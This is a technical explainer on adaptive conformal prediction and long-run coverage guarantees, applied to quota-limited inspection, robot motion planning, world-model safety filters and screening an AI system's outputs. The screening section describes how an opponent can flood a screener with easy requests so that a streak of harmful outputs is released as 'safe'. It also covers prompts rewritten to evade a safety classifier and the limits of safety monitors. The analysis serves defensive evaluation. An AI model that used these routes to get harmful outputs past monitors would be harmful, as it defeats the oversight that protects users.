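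| At the time up to T when its expected value is largest | T^(1/3) | Barrier |
| At the worst time in each run, chosen in hindsight | √T | Barrier |

For a million steps, these orders are about 14, 100 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

**Counting** requires a known final step. It starts with every sequence of hits and misses that stays within the quota throughout and uses it up by the end. At each step, the miss probability is the share of the remaining sequences in which the next outcome is a miss. With 20 parts, for example, the first nine lists must be full, one miss must fall among parts 10 to 19, and the other must fall on part 20. There are ten such sequences, so the miss probability on part 10 is 1/10. If that list succeeds, the probability on part 11 is 1/9, and so on.

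This method leaves less than one miss unused at the end, so the first term of the penalty stays small, and the second term grows only as log T. The method's misses have the same distribution as independent misses, given that those stay within the quota at every step and use it up exactly by the end. If αT is a whole number, independent misses do this with probability at least 1/(T(T + 1)), and the squared deviations of the method's miss probability from α sum to at most half the logarithm of the inverse of that probability.

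When the number of parts is a multiple of ten, the low final price always leads Counting to give the inspector an empty last list. The last correction becomes available just before the last part, and Counting must use it. This improves the calculated result because an empty set has size zero, but an empty list is useless to the inspector.

Counting also has a high price in the middle of a run, when it typically has a large reserve of unused misses. Mingrui Liu proves that any method with a final price of order log T must have an expected price of at least order √(T/log T) at some earlier time. If the line closes early, the price may not have fallen to its low final level.

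**Barrier** does not need to know when the run will end. It keeps the unused quota G_t between zero and an upper limit, L_t = 4 + ⌈t^(1/3)⌉, and sets the miss probability according to its position between them:

q_t = w_1/(w_0 + w_1), where

w_0 = (1 − α)Φ(G_{t−1} + α) and w_1 = αΦ(G_{t−1} + α − 1).

The arguments of Φ are the unused quota after a success and after a miss. The function Φ(z) = z(L_t − z) is largest halfway between the limits 0 and L_t, and is set to zero outside them. On part 1,001, where the upper limit is 15, Barrier's miss probability is 9.7% with seven misses unused, which is close to the target. It is 1.1% with one unused and 13.5% with 13. If a miss would bring the unused quota to zero or below, Barrier issues the full set. This rule is slightly stricter than the quota requires, so Barrier's first ten sets are full.

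The limit grows as T^(1/3) because of a trade-off between two losses. Holding up to L unused misses in reserve causes a loss of up to λL. A smaller L reduces this loss but requires larger adjustments to the miss probability, and the squares of those adjustments add up to a second loss of order T/L². The two losses have the same order when L is about T^(1/3).

The hindsight price is higher because of luck. If a method happens to miss more often than its miss probabilities imply, it must issue larger sets to stay within the quota, and each extra miss adds about λ to the price. Such luck adds up to order √T over T steps, and looking back over each run for the moment when the price was highest picks up this luck. A user who must decide when to stop based only on what has happened so far faces a price of order T^(1/3).

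In both methods, the quota only sets a maximum on misses. Gui and colleagues also set a minimum, which can force a miss even when the user would be happy with fewer.

### Assumptions behind the prices

The quota holds on any data, but the figures in the table require independent draws from one distribution, a fixed score and a full set of finite size. The scores must also have a continuous distribution. For miss probabilities q near α, the average size may exceed its tangent at α by at most a constant times (q − α)², which rules out a sharp corner. The curve j must lie above its tangent at α by at least a smaller constant times (q − α)² for every q. The score's own cutoff must also give the smallest possible sets at α.

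The last condition matters over long runs. If the score's sets are larger than the best available ones by Δ on average, Counting and Barrier both add about Δ of excess size at every step, and the total eventually exceeds any of the three increases in set size.

The requirement that the curve bend excludes outcomes that are uniform between 0 and 1. In that case j(q) = 1 − q, and varying the miss probability around a fixed average does not increase the average length of the sets. The alternating predictor then keeps the quota while adding less than one to the total length, however long the run. Its sets are as useless as before, even though their average length is as small as any method could achieve with 90% coverage.

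Neither Counting nor Barrier requires knowing the distribution, because both can take their cutoffs from the ranks of past scores. Doing so adds at most order log T to the expected length at any fixed time. In the example with j(q) = 1 − 5q/4 + q²/4, it added only 0.14 units of length for either method after 16,380 steps.

A starting reserve of corrections does not change the T^(1/3) order if its size is fixed or grows more slowly than T^(1/3) with the length of the run. A reserve that grows this way may still reduce the penalty in a run of practical length.

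### How much larger the sets become

In the same example, Counting's expected price at step 16,380 was 0.88, roughly the length of one ordinary interval. Barrier's largest expected price up to that point was 18.9, of which 18.0 came from unused quota. The best possible value was about 5.7, but the near-optimal method was given the distribution and the final step, so it could build up a reserve early and use it near the end.

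Barrier did not have the lowest price among the practical methods. The price was 10.2 for guarded ACI with a step size chosen for this run length, 11.1 for guarded ACI with decaying steps, and 11.5 for a version of Barrier with a narrower band. At 262,144 steps, the price was 43.9 for the default Barrier and 29.4 for guarded ACI with a step size chosen for that length. The T^(1/3) result is therefore of little use for choosing the best method at these lengths. With a step size that never changes, ACI's price eventually grows in proportion to T, because its working level keeps fluctuating.

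The extra size measured in hindsight was much larger. In runs of 262,144 steps, Barrier's peak extra size averaged 175, four times its largest expected extra size. A guard around the ideal intervals had an extra size of 160 on both measures. The guard saves nothing in advance, so it must issue full sets each time its quota runs out, and its extra size never falls again.

The experiment with real data used California house prices and two prediction models, with 160 runs of 5,160 predictions for each model. Interval lengths are given as fractions of the permitted price range.

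| Method | Miss rate | Average length, ridge regression | Average length, Extra Trees | Full sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACI without guard | 10.00% | 0.354 | 0.280 | 0.02% |
| ACI with guard | 9.84% | 0.364 | 0.291 | 1.7% |
| Barrier | 9.79% | 0.360 | 0.286 | 0.5% |

Without the guard, ACI exceeded the quota in every run, even though its final miss rate was on target. A typical run was about eight misses over the quota at its peak, and the worst run for each model was twelve over. The guard prevented every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer for one model and 4.1% longer for the other. Barrier's intervals were 1.3% and 1.8% shorter than those of guarded ACI, mainly because widening many intervals slightly adds less length than issuing a full set whenever the quota runs out.

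Mingrui Liu shuffled the houses before each run, so the comparison covers only stable data. If the data shifted, the quota would still hold, but the extra length might not stay at a few per cent. The experiment also could not confirm that the models' scores give the smallest possible intervals. The estimated gap was at most 0.003, but a gap of that size would add about 15 units of length over a run, compared with the 52 to 59 that the guard added to ACI.

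### What the inspector still doesn't know

An inspection line may stay within its repair budget and still have a poor list for the next part. Barrier is designed to raise the miss probability when many of its allowed misses are unused, and Counting sometimes issues a list that is certain to miss. The quota allows this because the budget covers the correction, but a correction may not undo all the harm from a missed fault.

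Saved corrections also allow long streaks of misses. After 1,000 parts without a miss, the guard would allow 111 misses in a row before it issued a full list. Barrier limits the unused quota, so it would allow at most 14 from that point, but such a streak could still cover a whole day's work.

The quota also counts all faults alike, so the tool could miss the fault on every part of a rare type, as the driving system did on rainy nights. Separate quotas for each type would prevent this and still keep the overall total within its limit. But each type would then need its own nine full lists. If a type makes up 5% of parts, its nine lists would be spread over about 180 parts.

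## Robot planning: one miss can end the run

On the inspection line, the budget allowed for a correction after each missed fault. A robot can't undo a collision with a pedestrian, but researchers have used adaptive prediction sets to plan robots' movements since at least 2022.

The planner predicts each pedestrian's position at each of the next few steps and draws a disc around each one. It then looks for a series of movements that leads towards the goal without entering a disc. The robot makes only the first movement, observes where everyone has gone, and plans again, a method called model predictive control.

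Each disc is a prediction set. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the cutoff is the disc's radius. Suppose the radius is 0.8 metres and the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people. The planner then keeps the robot at least 1.3 metres from the predicted position, so it is at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian if the pedestrian is anywhere inside the disc.

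### A drone and a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) used ACI to resize these regions after each observation. In the paper's simulations, a drone had to dodge a frisbee. It planned 20 times a second and looked ten steps, or half a second, ahead. Each of the ten steps had its own working level. The error of a five-step forecast is known only five steps later, so ACI updated the five-step level using the forecast made five steps earlier.

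They set out to keep the drone safe with a chosen probability at every step, but their theorem concerns an average. If the planner finds a permitted plan at every step, then

(1/T) Σ P(safe at step t) ≥ 1 − α − (α_1 + γ)/(γT).

Suppose a flight lasts three seconds, or 60 steps, and α, α_1 and γ all equal 0.05. The bound then allows an expected five unsafe steps, even though the first may destroy the drone.

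The experiments also departed from the theorem by combining ten step sizes, as DtACI does, and clipping the working level to between 0 and 1. The largest region was set by a physical limit on how far the obstacle could move in one step. That region may cover every possible position, but clipping the level still erases the record of past misses, as it did for electricity prices.

The table shows the results of 1,000 simulations for each target. The first comparison method estimates prediction errors by resampling, and the second, an extended Kalman filter, treats them as normally distributed.

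| Method | Coverage target | Permitted plan found | Frisbee avoided, if plan found | Average closest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACI | 97.5% | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.9 |
| Resampling | 97.5% | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Kalman filter | 97.5% | 97.1% | 100% | 5.3 |
| ACI | 95% | 80.9% | 100% | 2.7 |
| Resampling | 95% | 90.3% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Kalman filter | 95% | 97.6% | 100% | 4.3 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that ACI let the drone pass closer to the frisbee and so avoid unnecessary detours. But the avoidance rate excludes the simulations in which the planner found no permitted plan. If those count as failures, ACI succeeded in 83% and 81% of simulations, against 97% and 98% for the Kalman filter. They attribute the missing plans to sudden changes in region size when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

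### A miss without a collision

In the theorem, coverage implies safety, but a miss does not imply a collision, because a pedestrian may leave the disc on the side away from the robot. If the planner always finds a permitted move, 90% coverage means at least 90% of steps are safe, and the true share may be much higher.

In *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, Hu (2026) measured prediction misses for a simulated quadrotor in traffic that never gives way. Each plan led to a safe place outside the traffic lanes, an average of 89 control steps away. An obstacle left its predicted region at some point in 17% of plans. But the quadrotor usually replaced its plan after one or two steps, so most of these misses concerned movements it never made. The miss rate for the movements it made was 0.093%, and there were no collisions.

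The completion and collision figures imply 576 runs. If the runs were independent, zero collisions would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.5% per run.

The long-run guarantee explains little of this success. Hu's method adjusts an upper limit on the obstacles' acceleration to target a miss rate of 1%, but the actual rate for individual obstacles was 10%. The method caps this limit at 1 metre per second squared, and some obstacles accelerated faster. The cap prevented an increase for roughly 19% of plans, and the bound on misses loosens each time this happens. Hu calls the absence of collisions "a statistical outcome rather than an unconditional guarantee".

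*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) also limits the size of its sets so that the robot can move. Its average coverage was between 79% and 88%, below the 90% target.

### No next step after a collision

ACI makes up for a miss by widening later sets, but after a collision there may be no later steps.

Suppose a robot crosses a square in ten steps and hits someone on the tenth. An operator repairs it and sends it out again with the same working level, and the next crossing ends the same way. Nine successes shift the working level as far as one miss shifts it the other way, so this cycle can repeat indefinitely under ACI. Coverage is then exactly the 90% target, but every crossing ends in a collision. With a 99% target, every 100-step crossing could end the same way.

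Even if a miss doesn't end the run, the correction can come too late. With the usual settings (α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005), ACI can miss 23 times in a row before it outputs a full set. For a drone that plans 20 times a second, 23 misses take just over a second.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends long-run coverage from single steps to the planner's whole horizon and derives a guarantee of "asymptotic long-run safety". This addresses errors that build up along a plan, but the guarantee still applies to the limit of a long run, and a robot may not survive that long.

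### When no permitted move is left

The proof of ACI's coverage relies on full sets, which contain every possible outcome. A full set is useless but safe in a forecast, whereas in a planner it forbids every position the robot could occupy. The proof that coverage makes the robot safe assumes that a permitted move always exists, so it no longer applies when ACI issues a full set.

Stopping does not always keep a robot safe. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. When ACI's sets became infinite, the robot stood still, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. At other times the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve. With a 99% coverage target, the ACI planner collided at both step sizes tested, and also with a fixed level. These results come from a single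 scene, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

Hu shows that worst-case planning allows far more runs to be completed when other traffic gives way. When traffic avoids a stopped quadrotor, braking is always a safe last resort. In a simulated crowd, planning for the obstacles' worst permitted acceleration eliminated all 39 collisions but reduced the share of completed runs from 95.5% to 83.1%. When traffic does not give way, braking in a lane is dangerous, and at most 0.69% of runs were completed under worst-case planning.

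Hu solves this by approving a plan only if it ends in a refuge outside the traffic lanes. If the planner can't find a new plan that passes the check, the robot continues with the last one that did, so it still has a move when the set is very large. With adaptive limits on acceleration and a learned set of escape manoeuvres, the quadrotor completed 75.7% of runs in traffic that does not give way. With a fixed limit chosen in advance, it completed only 13.2%. A simpler system that avoids nearby obstacles without checking for a refuge completed 97.2%, but had ten collisions.

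This approach requires a refuge that the robot can reach, and the obstacles must stay within their predicted regions until the robot gets there or replaces the plan.

### When people react to the robot

In the earlier cases, the forecaster's prediction sets did not affect the outcomes. In robot planning they can, because the sets determine how the robot moves, and a pedestrian may stop if the robot comes too close.

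Changes in a robot's own behaviour undermine per-step methods that use recorded trajectories. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes a robot that records how others move around it and computes safety margins from the data. Once the robot keeps those margins, others move differently in response, and the margins no longer fit.

Their remedy is to record new trajectories and recompute the margins until they settle. They prove that this works if others react weakly enough to each change in the margins that the next change is smaller by a fixed factor. If the factor is one half, a change of 10 centimetres leads to one of at most 5, then 2.5. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal methods. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead enlarges the safety radius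 before each change in the robot's behaviour, to allow for the expected reaction.

ACI's long-run coverage guarantee still holds despite these reactions, because it applies to any sequence, including one that depends on the robot's earlier actions. Dixit and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer adaptive sets to sets calibrated in advance.

### Guarantees for a whole trajectory

A robot's user usually wants to know the chance that the robot will complete the whole trip without a violation. If the steps are independent and each is safe with probability 99%, a trip of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

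The union bound gives a guarantee without assuming that misses are independent. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. Over 100 steps, 99.95% coverage per step is therefore enough to keep the total risk at or below 5%, because each step adds at most 0.05%.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use this to prove that a robot keeps its safety distance throughout a trip with probability at least 1 − δ. They divide the total risk δ by the number of steps T and apply split conformal prediction at each step. The theorem has three main assumptions:

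- The calibration trajectories are independent draws from the distribution that the robot will meet.
- The robot's movements do not change how pedestrians behave.
- The planner finds a permitted move at every step.

High coverage per step requires a lot of data. At 99.95%, a finite cutoff needs at least 1,999 calibration trajectories. The union bound can also be too conservative. Suppose 5% of pedestrians run, and the discs miss them at every step but always cover everyone else. Coverage per step is then 95%, yet 95% of trajectories have no misses.

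A single cutoff computed from the largest error on each calibration trajectory avoids dividing the risk among steps. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) presents the argument. If the trajectories are exchangeable, so are their largest errors, and the rank argument then guarantees that a new trajectory stays within the cutoff at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The steps within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way. For a 5% total risk, 19 calibration trajectories are enough for a finite cutoff, however many steps each contains.

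The drawback is that forecasts further ahead tend to have larger errors, which determine the margin for every step. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) scales the errors before taking the maximum. It also points out that the guarantee does not hold for all candidate plans a planner examines at once. A planner that picks the best-looking plan may pick one that looks good because its prediction is wrong.

Lindemann and colleagues tested their method in CARLA, a driving simulator, at a crossing with four pedestrians. The car violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs, and 99.985% of the one-step prediction sets contained the pedestrians' true positions, against a required 99.83%. In a second simulation, the sets covered 498 of 500 whole trajectories (99.6%), against a target of 95%.

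The theorem does not strictly apply to the CARLA test. Because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, the researchers divided the 5% risk by 30 instead of by the run's 60 steps, so the union bound limits the risk over a full run to 10%. They also let the planner violate the safety constraint with a penalty, so it would always find a move. For predictions a given number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius computed for any time in the run.

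Even a valid guarantee of this kind covers one trip at a time. If each trip has a 5% risk of a violation, an operator running 1,000 trips a day should expect about 50 violations a day.

Giving ACI a very strict target does not solve the problem, because the first miss could still happen. With α = 0.0005 and γ = 0.005, a single miss lowers the working level from 0.0005 to about −0.0045, and each success raises it by only 0.0000025. The next 1,800 or so prediction sets would then include every possible outcome, which would block every move for a minute and a half at 20 plans a second.

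### A safety filter for a learned world model

Cao and Bansal (2026) combine ACI with calibration on whole trajectories in *When World Models Lie*. They study robots that rely on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. Before the robot carries out an action, a safety filter assigns the predicted next state a value V, which is negative if even the safest later actions can't prevent failure. If V is too low, a safe policy takes over.

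The filter learns V from the model's own predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a vase will stay upright, V will be too high and the safe policy may take over too late.

Cao and Bansal therefore compare each predicted state with the state inferred from the next images. ACI uses the past errors to set a radius, and the filter acts on the lowest V found within that radius of the next prediction. They cap the radius because states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. They set the cap from calibration trajectories and start the radius there, so the filter is most cautious when it has little data.

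Their theorem assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is then at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + γ)/(γT).

Here α_traj is the share of steps on which errors may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the probability that a trajectory exceeds that share.

The bound with the simulated robot arm's settings is 30% plus 17/T, or 47% after 100 steps, and it holds with probability 95%. For the real arm, it is 45% plus 17/T, with probability 75%. Because only excess misses matter here, the last term could be reduced to 5/T, but the real arm's bound would still be 50% after 100 steps. The theorem also covers only errors in the latent state, not failures of the robot. Cao and Bansal say that their method "does not provide formal safety guarantees", and that exchangeability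 can break if the safe policy takes actions missing from the calibration data.

The case for the filter is therefore experimental. The baselines were:

- LatentSafe, which does not adapt.
- UNISafe, which treats a state as unsafe if several models disagree about it.
- ACoFi, which uses ACI to adjust the safety threshold but measures inconsistencies in V instead of prediction errors.

In a simple driving simulation, a slippery zone made the car move 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. The models' predictions were all wrong in the same way, so UNISafe detected no disagreement, and ACoFi's measure stayed at zero for several steps. The cars using these two methods crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the prediction error as soon as the car entered the zone and steered the car away from the obstacle.

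The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With ordinary model errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the baselines'. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its images, the new filter had the highest success rate, while UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled. Cao and Bansal point out that a failure is worse than a stall because it is irreversible, whereas a stalled arm can still continue. A user who cares mainly about avoiding failures might prefer UNISafe in these conditions.

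The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally failed. When the images arrived ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best baseline. Because the movements were recorded, these runs do not test how well the arm would continue the task after an intervention.

In all these tests, the filter can help only if a prediction error appears before the failure. The car met the slippery zone before the obstacle, which left time to react. If the zone had begun just in front of the obstacle, the radius might have widened too late.

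### The case for adaptive sets

Supporters of adaptive methods do not claim that a long-run average prevents every accident. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that safety often cannot be guaranteed at every step when the environment is unknown and changing, so they propose limiting how often violations occur and how much harm they do.

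They also criticise ordinary ACI as "severity-blind", because it responds to a near miss and a disaster in the same way. In their version, a miss counts as 1 + βc, where c is the severity of the resulting violation from 0 to 1. With β = 4, the worst violation counts as five misses when the next sets are widened. If the long-run target is 10%, the worst violations can then make up at most 2% of steps. This is stricter than ACI, but for a robot that plans 20 times a second, it still allows one such violation every two and a half seconds on average.

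Lekeufack and colleagues argue that the prediction sets are the problem. ACI widens every set after a wrong prediction, even if the pedestrian was far away and irrelevant to the robot's route. Their conformal controller adjusts the decision directly, by changing how heavily the planner weighs keeping its distance. The update has the same form as ACI's, with a loss in place of the miss indicator. The theorem guarantees that the average loss stays close to its target if some setting is cautious enough to bring the loss down within a fixed number of steps. With prediction sets, the full set always meets this condition, but a robot may have no equally safe action.

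In the pedestrian scene, the controller avoided collisions at three of four step sizes and reached the goal in 16 to 17 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 for the ACI planner. The controller's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. A planner that ignored pedestrians averaged 4.1 metres and still hit someone. At its smallest step size, the controller also averaged above the target, at 3.3 metres, but collided.

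## Screening an AI system's outputs: which safety claims the guarantees support

A chatbot's bad answer is usually easier to correct than a collision, so screening looks like a better use for a long-run guarantee. Suppose a company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day, and a classifier estimates how likely each one is to be safe. ACI turns each estimate into a prediction set. The company releases an output if its set contains only "safe", blocks it if the set contains only "unsafe", and sends it to a person if the set contains both labels or neither. ACI counts an empty set as a miss, even though a person reviews the output.

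Suppose α = 0.01, γ = 0.005, the working level starts at 0.01, and the company learns each true label before the next output. The bound of Gibbs and Candès is then (0.99 + 0.005)/0.005 = 199. At every point, total misses are within 199 of 1% of the outputs so far, whatever users ask and however the AI system changes. The limit on misses above that 1% is again much lower, at 3.

### What the company can plan for

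In 30 days the system produces 300,000 outputs, of which the screener mislabels at most 3,003. If each error costs at most $20 to correct, a budget of $60,060 is enough for the month. The company can set this budget without forecasting its users' behaviour, but only if errors can be corrected afterwards.

An operator can't plan as tightly for a single day. If the level has risen during a quiet period, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) allows about 300 misses in one day, about 200 of them in a row.

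A user also can't infer from the bound how far to trust a particular "safe" label, because the 1% is a share of all outputs, including those that go to people. If the screener decides only 1,000 outputs a day by itself, 100 misses are 10% of its decisions. In the worst case, the classifier is wrong whenever the set contains a single label. ACI then issues about 99 full sets for every miss, so people review 9,900 outputs a day and all 100 automatic decisions are wrong. The long-run guarantee would still hold, even though the reviews would take 330 hours a day at two minutes per output.

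The level sometimes falls below zero by chance, which sends outputs to reviewers even if the classifier is sure of them. By Zaffran and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the level on stable data is about 0.005, so zero is only two standard deviations below the target. By a rough calculation, these random dips would send reviewers about 1% of outputs, or 100 a day.

The bound gives equal weight to blocking a harmless answer and releasing a harmful one. If 50 outputs a day are unsafe, the screener could release all of them and still stay about 50 misses under the limit. As with the rare groups in the driving example, it helps to keep a separate level for each true label. The company would update the "unsafe" level only after an output turns out to be unsafe. Of 1,500 unsafe outputs in a month, at most 18 would then get a set without "unsafe" in it. But three early misses would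 put "unsafe" into every set until 97 more unsafe outputs had arrived, so the screener would release nothing without review for about two days.

### Opponents who wait

An opponent who reacts to the screener's prediction sets can't push total misses above ACI's limit but can choose which outputs the screener gets wrong and when.

Suppose the screener takes its cutoffs from a fixed sample of past scores, and an opponent sends 10,000 harmless requests that the classifier finds very easy. Each success raises the level by 0.00005, so the level goes from 0.01 to 0.51, and the cutoff drops from the 99th percentile of past scores to the 49th. A harmful output that looks slightly doubtful would have been labelled "both" before these requests, but now gets "safe". The opponent can get 104 such outputs released in a row before ACI returns to full sets. That makes 104 misses in 10,104 outputs, or 1.03%,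 which the guarantee allows. Without the harmless requests, a streak of misses would have ended after three.

Ordinary traffic would make this attack harder, because the narrower sets would start to miss ordinary outputs, and those misses would bring the level back down. The company can also cap the level from above, for example at 0.02. Unlike clipping at zero, an upper cap erases only credit for past successes, so the limit on excess misses still holds. With the cap, any stretch of outputs can have at most 5 misses more than the target rate allows, so a day can have at most 105. The company loses the guarantee against too few misses, which it probably never wanted, and may have to review more outputs.

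In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested ACI on difficult orderings. They imagine a hospital contract that allows at most 5% of a medical chatbot's released answers to fail an automatic check, measured continuously. A long-run average doesn't suit this contract because, they write, "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". They rearranged medical and mathematical test questions in 16 adversarial ways and ran each setting ten times. ACI exceeded the running limit in 135 of the 160 streams.

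The paper's own method did not exceed the permitted failure rate in any of the 16 adversarial settings. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, it tracks the evidence that answers passing the threshold fail the check less often than permitted. It releases answers at the loosest threshold with enough evidence, and releases nothing until one qualifies. The paper's summary says the method kept releasing answers in every setting, but the method released none in 9 of the 16 adversarial settings. On eight benchmarks without adversarial ordering, it released 53% of answers on average, with permitted failure rates of 5% to 25%.

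ACI doesn't guarantee that such a limit will be met, and it counts misses among all outputs, not just released ones. The new method's theorem is also slightly weaker than what the contract requires. It guarantees that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays below the limit plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released, and its proof requires that the data not drift too fast. The method also needs the automatic check's result for every released answer.

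### Where the true labels come from

Whenever the prediction set contains both labels, a human reviewer supplies the true one. That label doesn't affect ACI's update, because a full set can't miss. Apart from empty sets, misses occur only among outputs that the screener released or blocked by itself, and nobody reviews those outputs.

If the software records every unchecked output as a success, the level keeps rising until 1% of outputs are empty sets, which are the only misses the log can contain. The logged miss rate then looks exactly on target, whatever the true miss rate is.

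Random checks are a better solution. The company could have people check 5% of outputs, chosen at random after the screener has issued its set, and update ACI only on those. In 30 days they would check about 15,000 outputs and find at most 153 misses. Multiplying by 20 gives a limit of about 3,060 misses across all outputs, but the sampling adds a standard deviation of about 240, so the limit is no longer certain. ACI also reacts more slowly, because from its starting level it needs three checked misses before it issues full sets. By then the screener will have made about 60 misses on average.

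*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* studies a stricter arrangement, in which the system learns the label only if it hands the case to a person instead of issuing a set. Its method hands over a random fraction T^(−1/3) of T cases, or 464 out of 10,000. With m possible cutoffs, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where the user chooses β between 0 and 1. Even at β = 1, which removes any reward for small sets, 32 cutoffs guarantee only 78% coverage in a run of one day. A run long enough to guarantee 99% would last 29 years. The guarantee is somewhat pessimistic for a screener because it counts every case handed to a person as a miss.

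Coverage in the experiments exceeded the guarantee. The task was to classify prompts to a language model as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. With 64 cutoffs and β = 0.75, the method covered 72.1% of the rewritten prompts, compared with a guarantee of about 48%. Its sets contained three of the 14 labels on average. ACI, which received every true label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest given that the new method received only about 5% of the true labels.

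This guarantee assumes that the opponent chooses the whole sequence in advance. Real users can change their prompts after seeing which ones get through.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) allows for an opponent who reacts to the system. The system either answers a question or says "I don't know", and learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it gives. It can use one verdict to evaluate many confidence thresholds, because every threshold that would have let the answer through would have led to the same verdict. With 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the bound allows the number of wrong answers to exceed its target by up to 13% of all questions in a run of 10,000, and by up to 0.7% in a run of 3.65 million, which is a year of the company's traffic.

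In a simulated dialogue of 15,000 questions, GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers 19% of the time without the method. With it, about 11% of the answers it gave were wrong, slightly above the 10% target. In another test, a simulated user first asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more often. The user then mixed in hard questions that the system was overconfident about, but the error rate stayed below the 20% target.

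The error rate also depended on the mix of questions. When 80% of questions came from the harder of two datasets, it reached 13.8% after 60,000 questions, against a target of 10%. Whatever the mix, the error rate stayed between 16% and 21% on the harder dataset and between 5% and 7% on the easier one. Lee and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the whole stream, not each dataset.

A smaller language model labeled the outputs in these tests, and it agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time. Labeling errors matter because the guarantees apply to the recorded labels. If the company's reviewers mislabel 2% of outputs and the recorded miss rate is 1%, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

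Partial feedback is a bigger problem with 14 labels than with two, because a report that the set missed no longer reveals the true label. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers systems that receive the true label only when the set contains it, and notes that most methods for adversarial data assume the label is always available.

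### A bound for the next output

Someone deciding whether to trust the next label needs a per-step guarantee, and a weaker one is available when the data shift slowly. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives each past score a fixed weight, usually higher for recent ones, and takes the cutoff from the weighted scores. For any data, the next set covers with probability at least

1 − α − Σ w_i d_i.

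Here w_i is the weight of past output i divided by the total weight of all past outputs and the new one. The distance d_i, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the whole list of scores would change if output i and the new output were swapped. If outputs are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two outputs. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

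Suppose each score has 0.999 times the weight of the next one, so the cutoff depends mainly on the last few thousand outputs. If the distribution of outputs moves by 0.01 a day on this scale, the sum is at most 0.2 percentage points, and the next output has at most a 1.2% chance of a miss. If it moves by 0.1 a day, the limit on that chance is 3%. If the distribution jumps by 0.05 overnight, the limit is about 11% for the first output of the morning and falls to 2% after about 2,300 outputs.

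The company needs its own reason to believe the shift is this small, since the theorem doesn't provide one. It also has to choose the weights in advance. Setting them all to zero removes the loss of coverage, but every output then gets "both". Against an opponent who reacts to the screener, the distances may be close to 1, which would make the bound meaningless. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead weights past prompts by how close they are in meaning to new ones. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this method had better coverage than standard conformal prediction when the subject changed.

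Another approach needs no labels after deployment. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that raises an alarm when a second model's safety rating of an unfolding answer drops below a threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm on a safe answer stays below a chosen level. The guarantee requires new conversations to be exchangeable with the examples, so a new style of attack could break it.

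A limit on false alarms is also weak evidence of how much harm the monitor catches. With a rating model trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset. With a general-purpose safety model, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another, although false alarms stayed within their limit in both. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that limits missed detections, which would support a safety claim more directly.

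### Watching the miss rate

A company that can't rule out a large shift can at least try to detect one. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes an alarm based on a running product. To test a 1% miss rate against a 2% rate, the company starts the product at 1, doubles it after each miss and reduces it by about 1% after each success. If the chance of a miss never exceeds 1%, the chance that the product reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the company watches.

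If the miss rate of a screener with a fixed cutoff rises to 2%, the alarm goes off after about 1,200 labelled outputs, or about 180 if the rate rises to 5%. With 500 random checks a day, the delay is about two and a half days at 2% and about nine hours at 5%.

The same alarm would never go off if the company applied it to ACI's own sets from the first day. Under ACI, the number of misses can exceed 1% of outputs by at most 3, so the product can never exceed about 8, even if the classifier fails completely. The failure doesn't show up in the misses because ACI sends more outputs to people. The company would learn more by monitoring the share of full sets, or the misses that a fixed cutoff would have produced.

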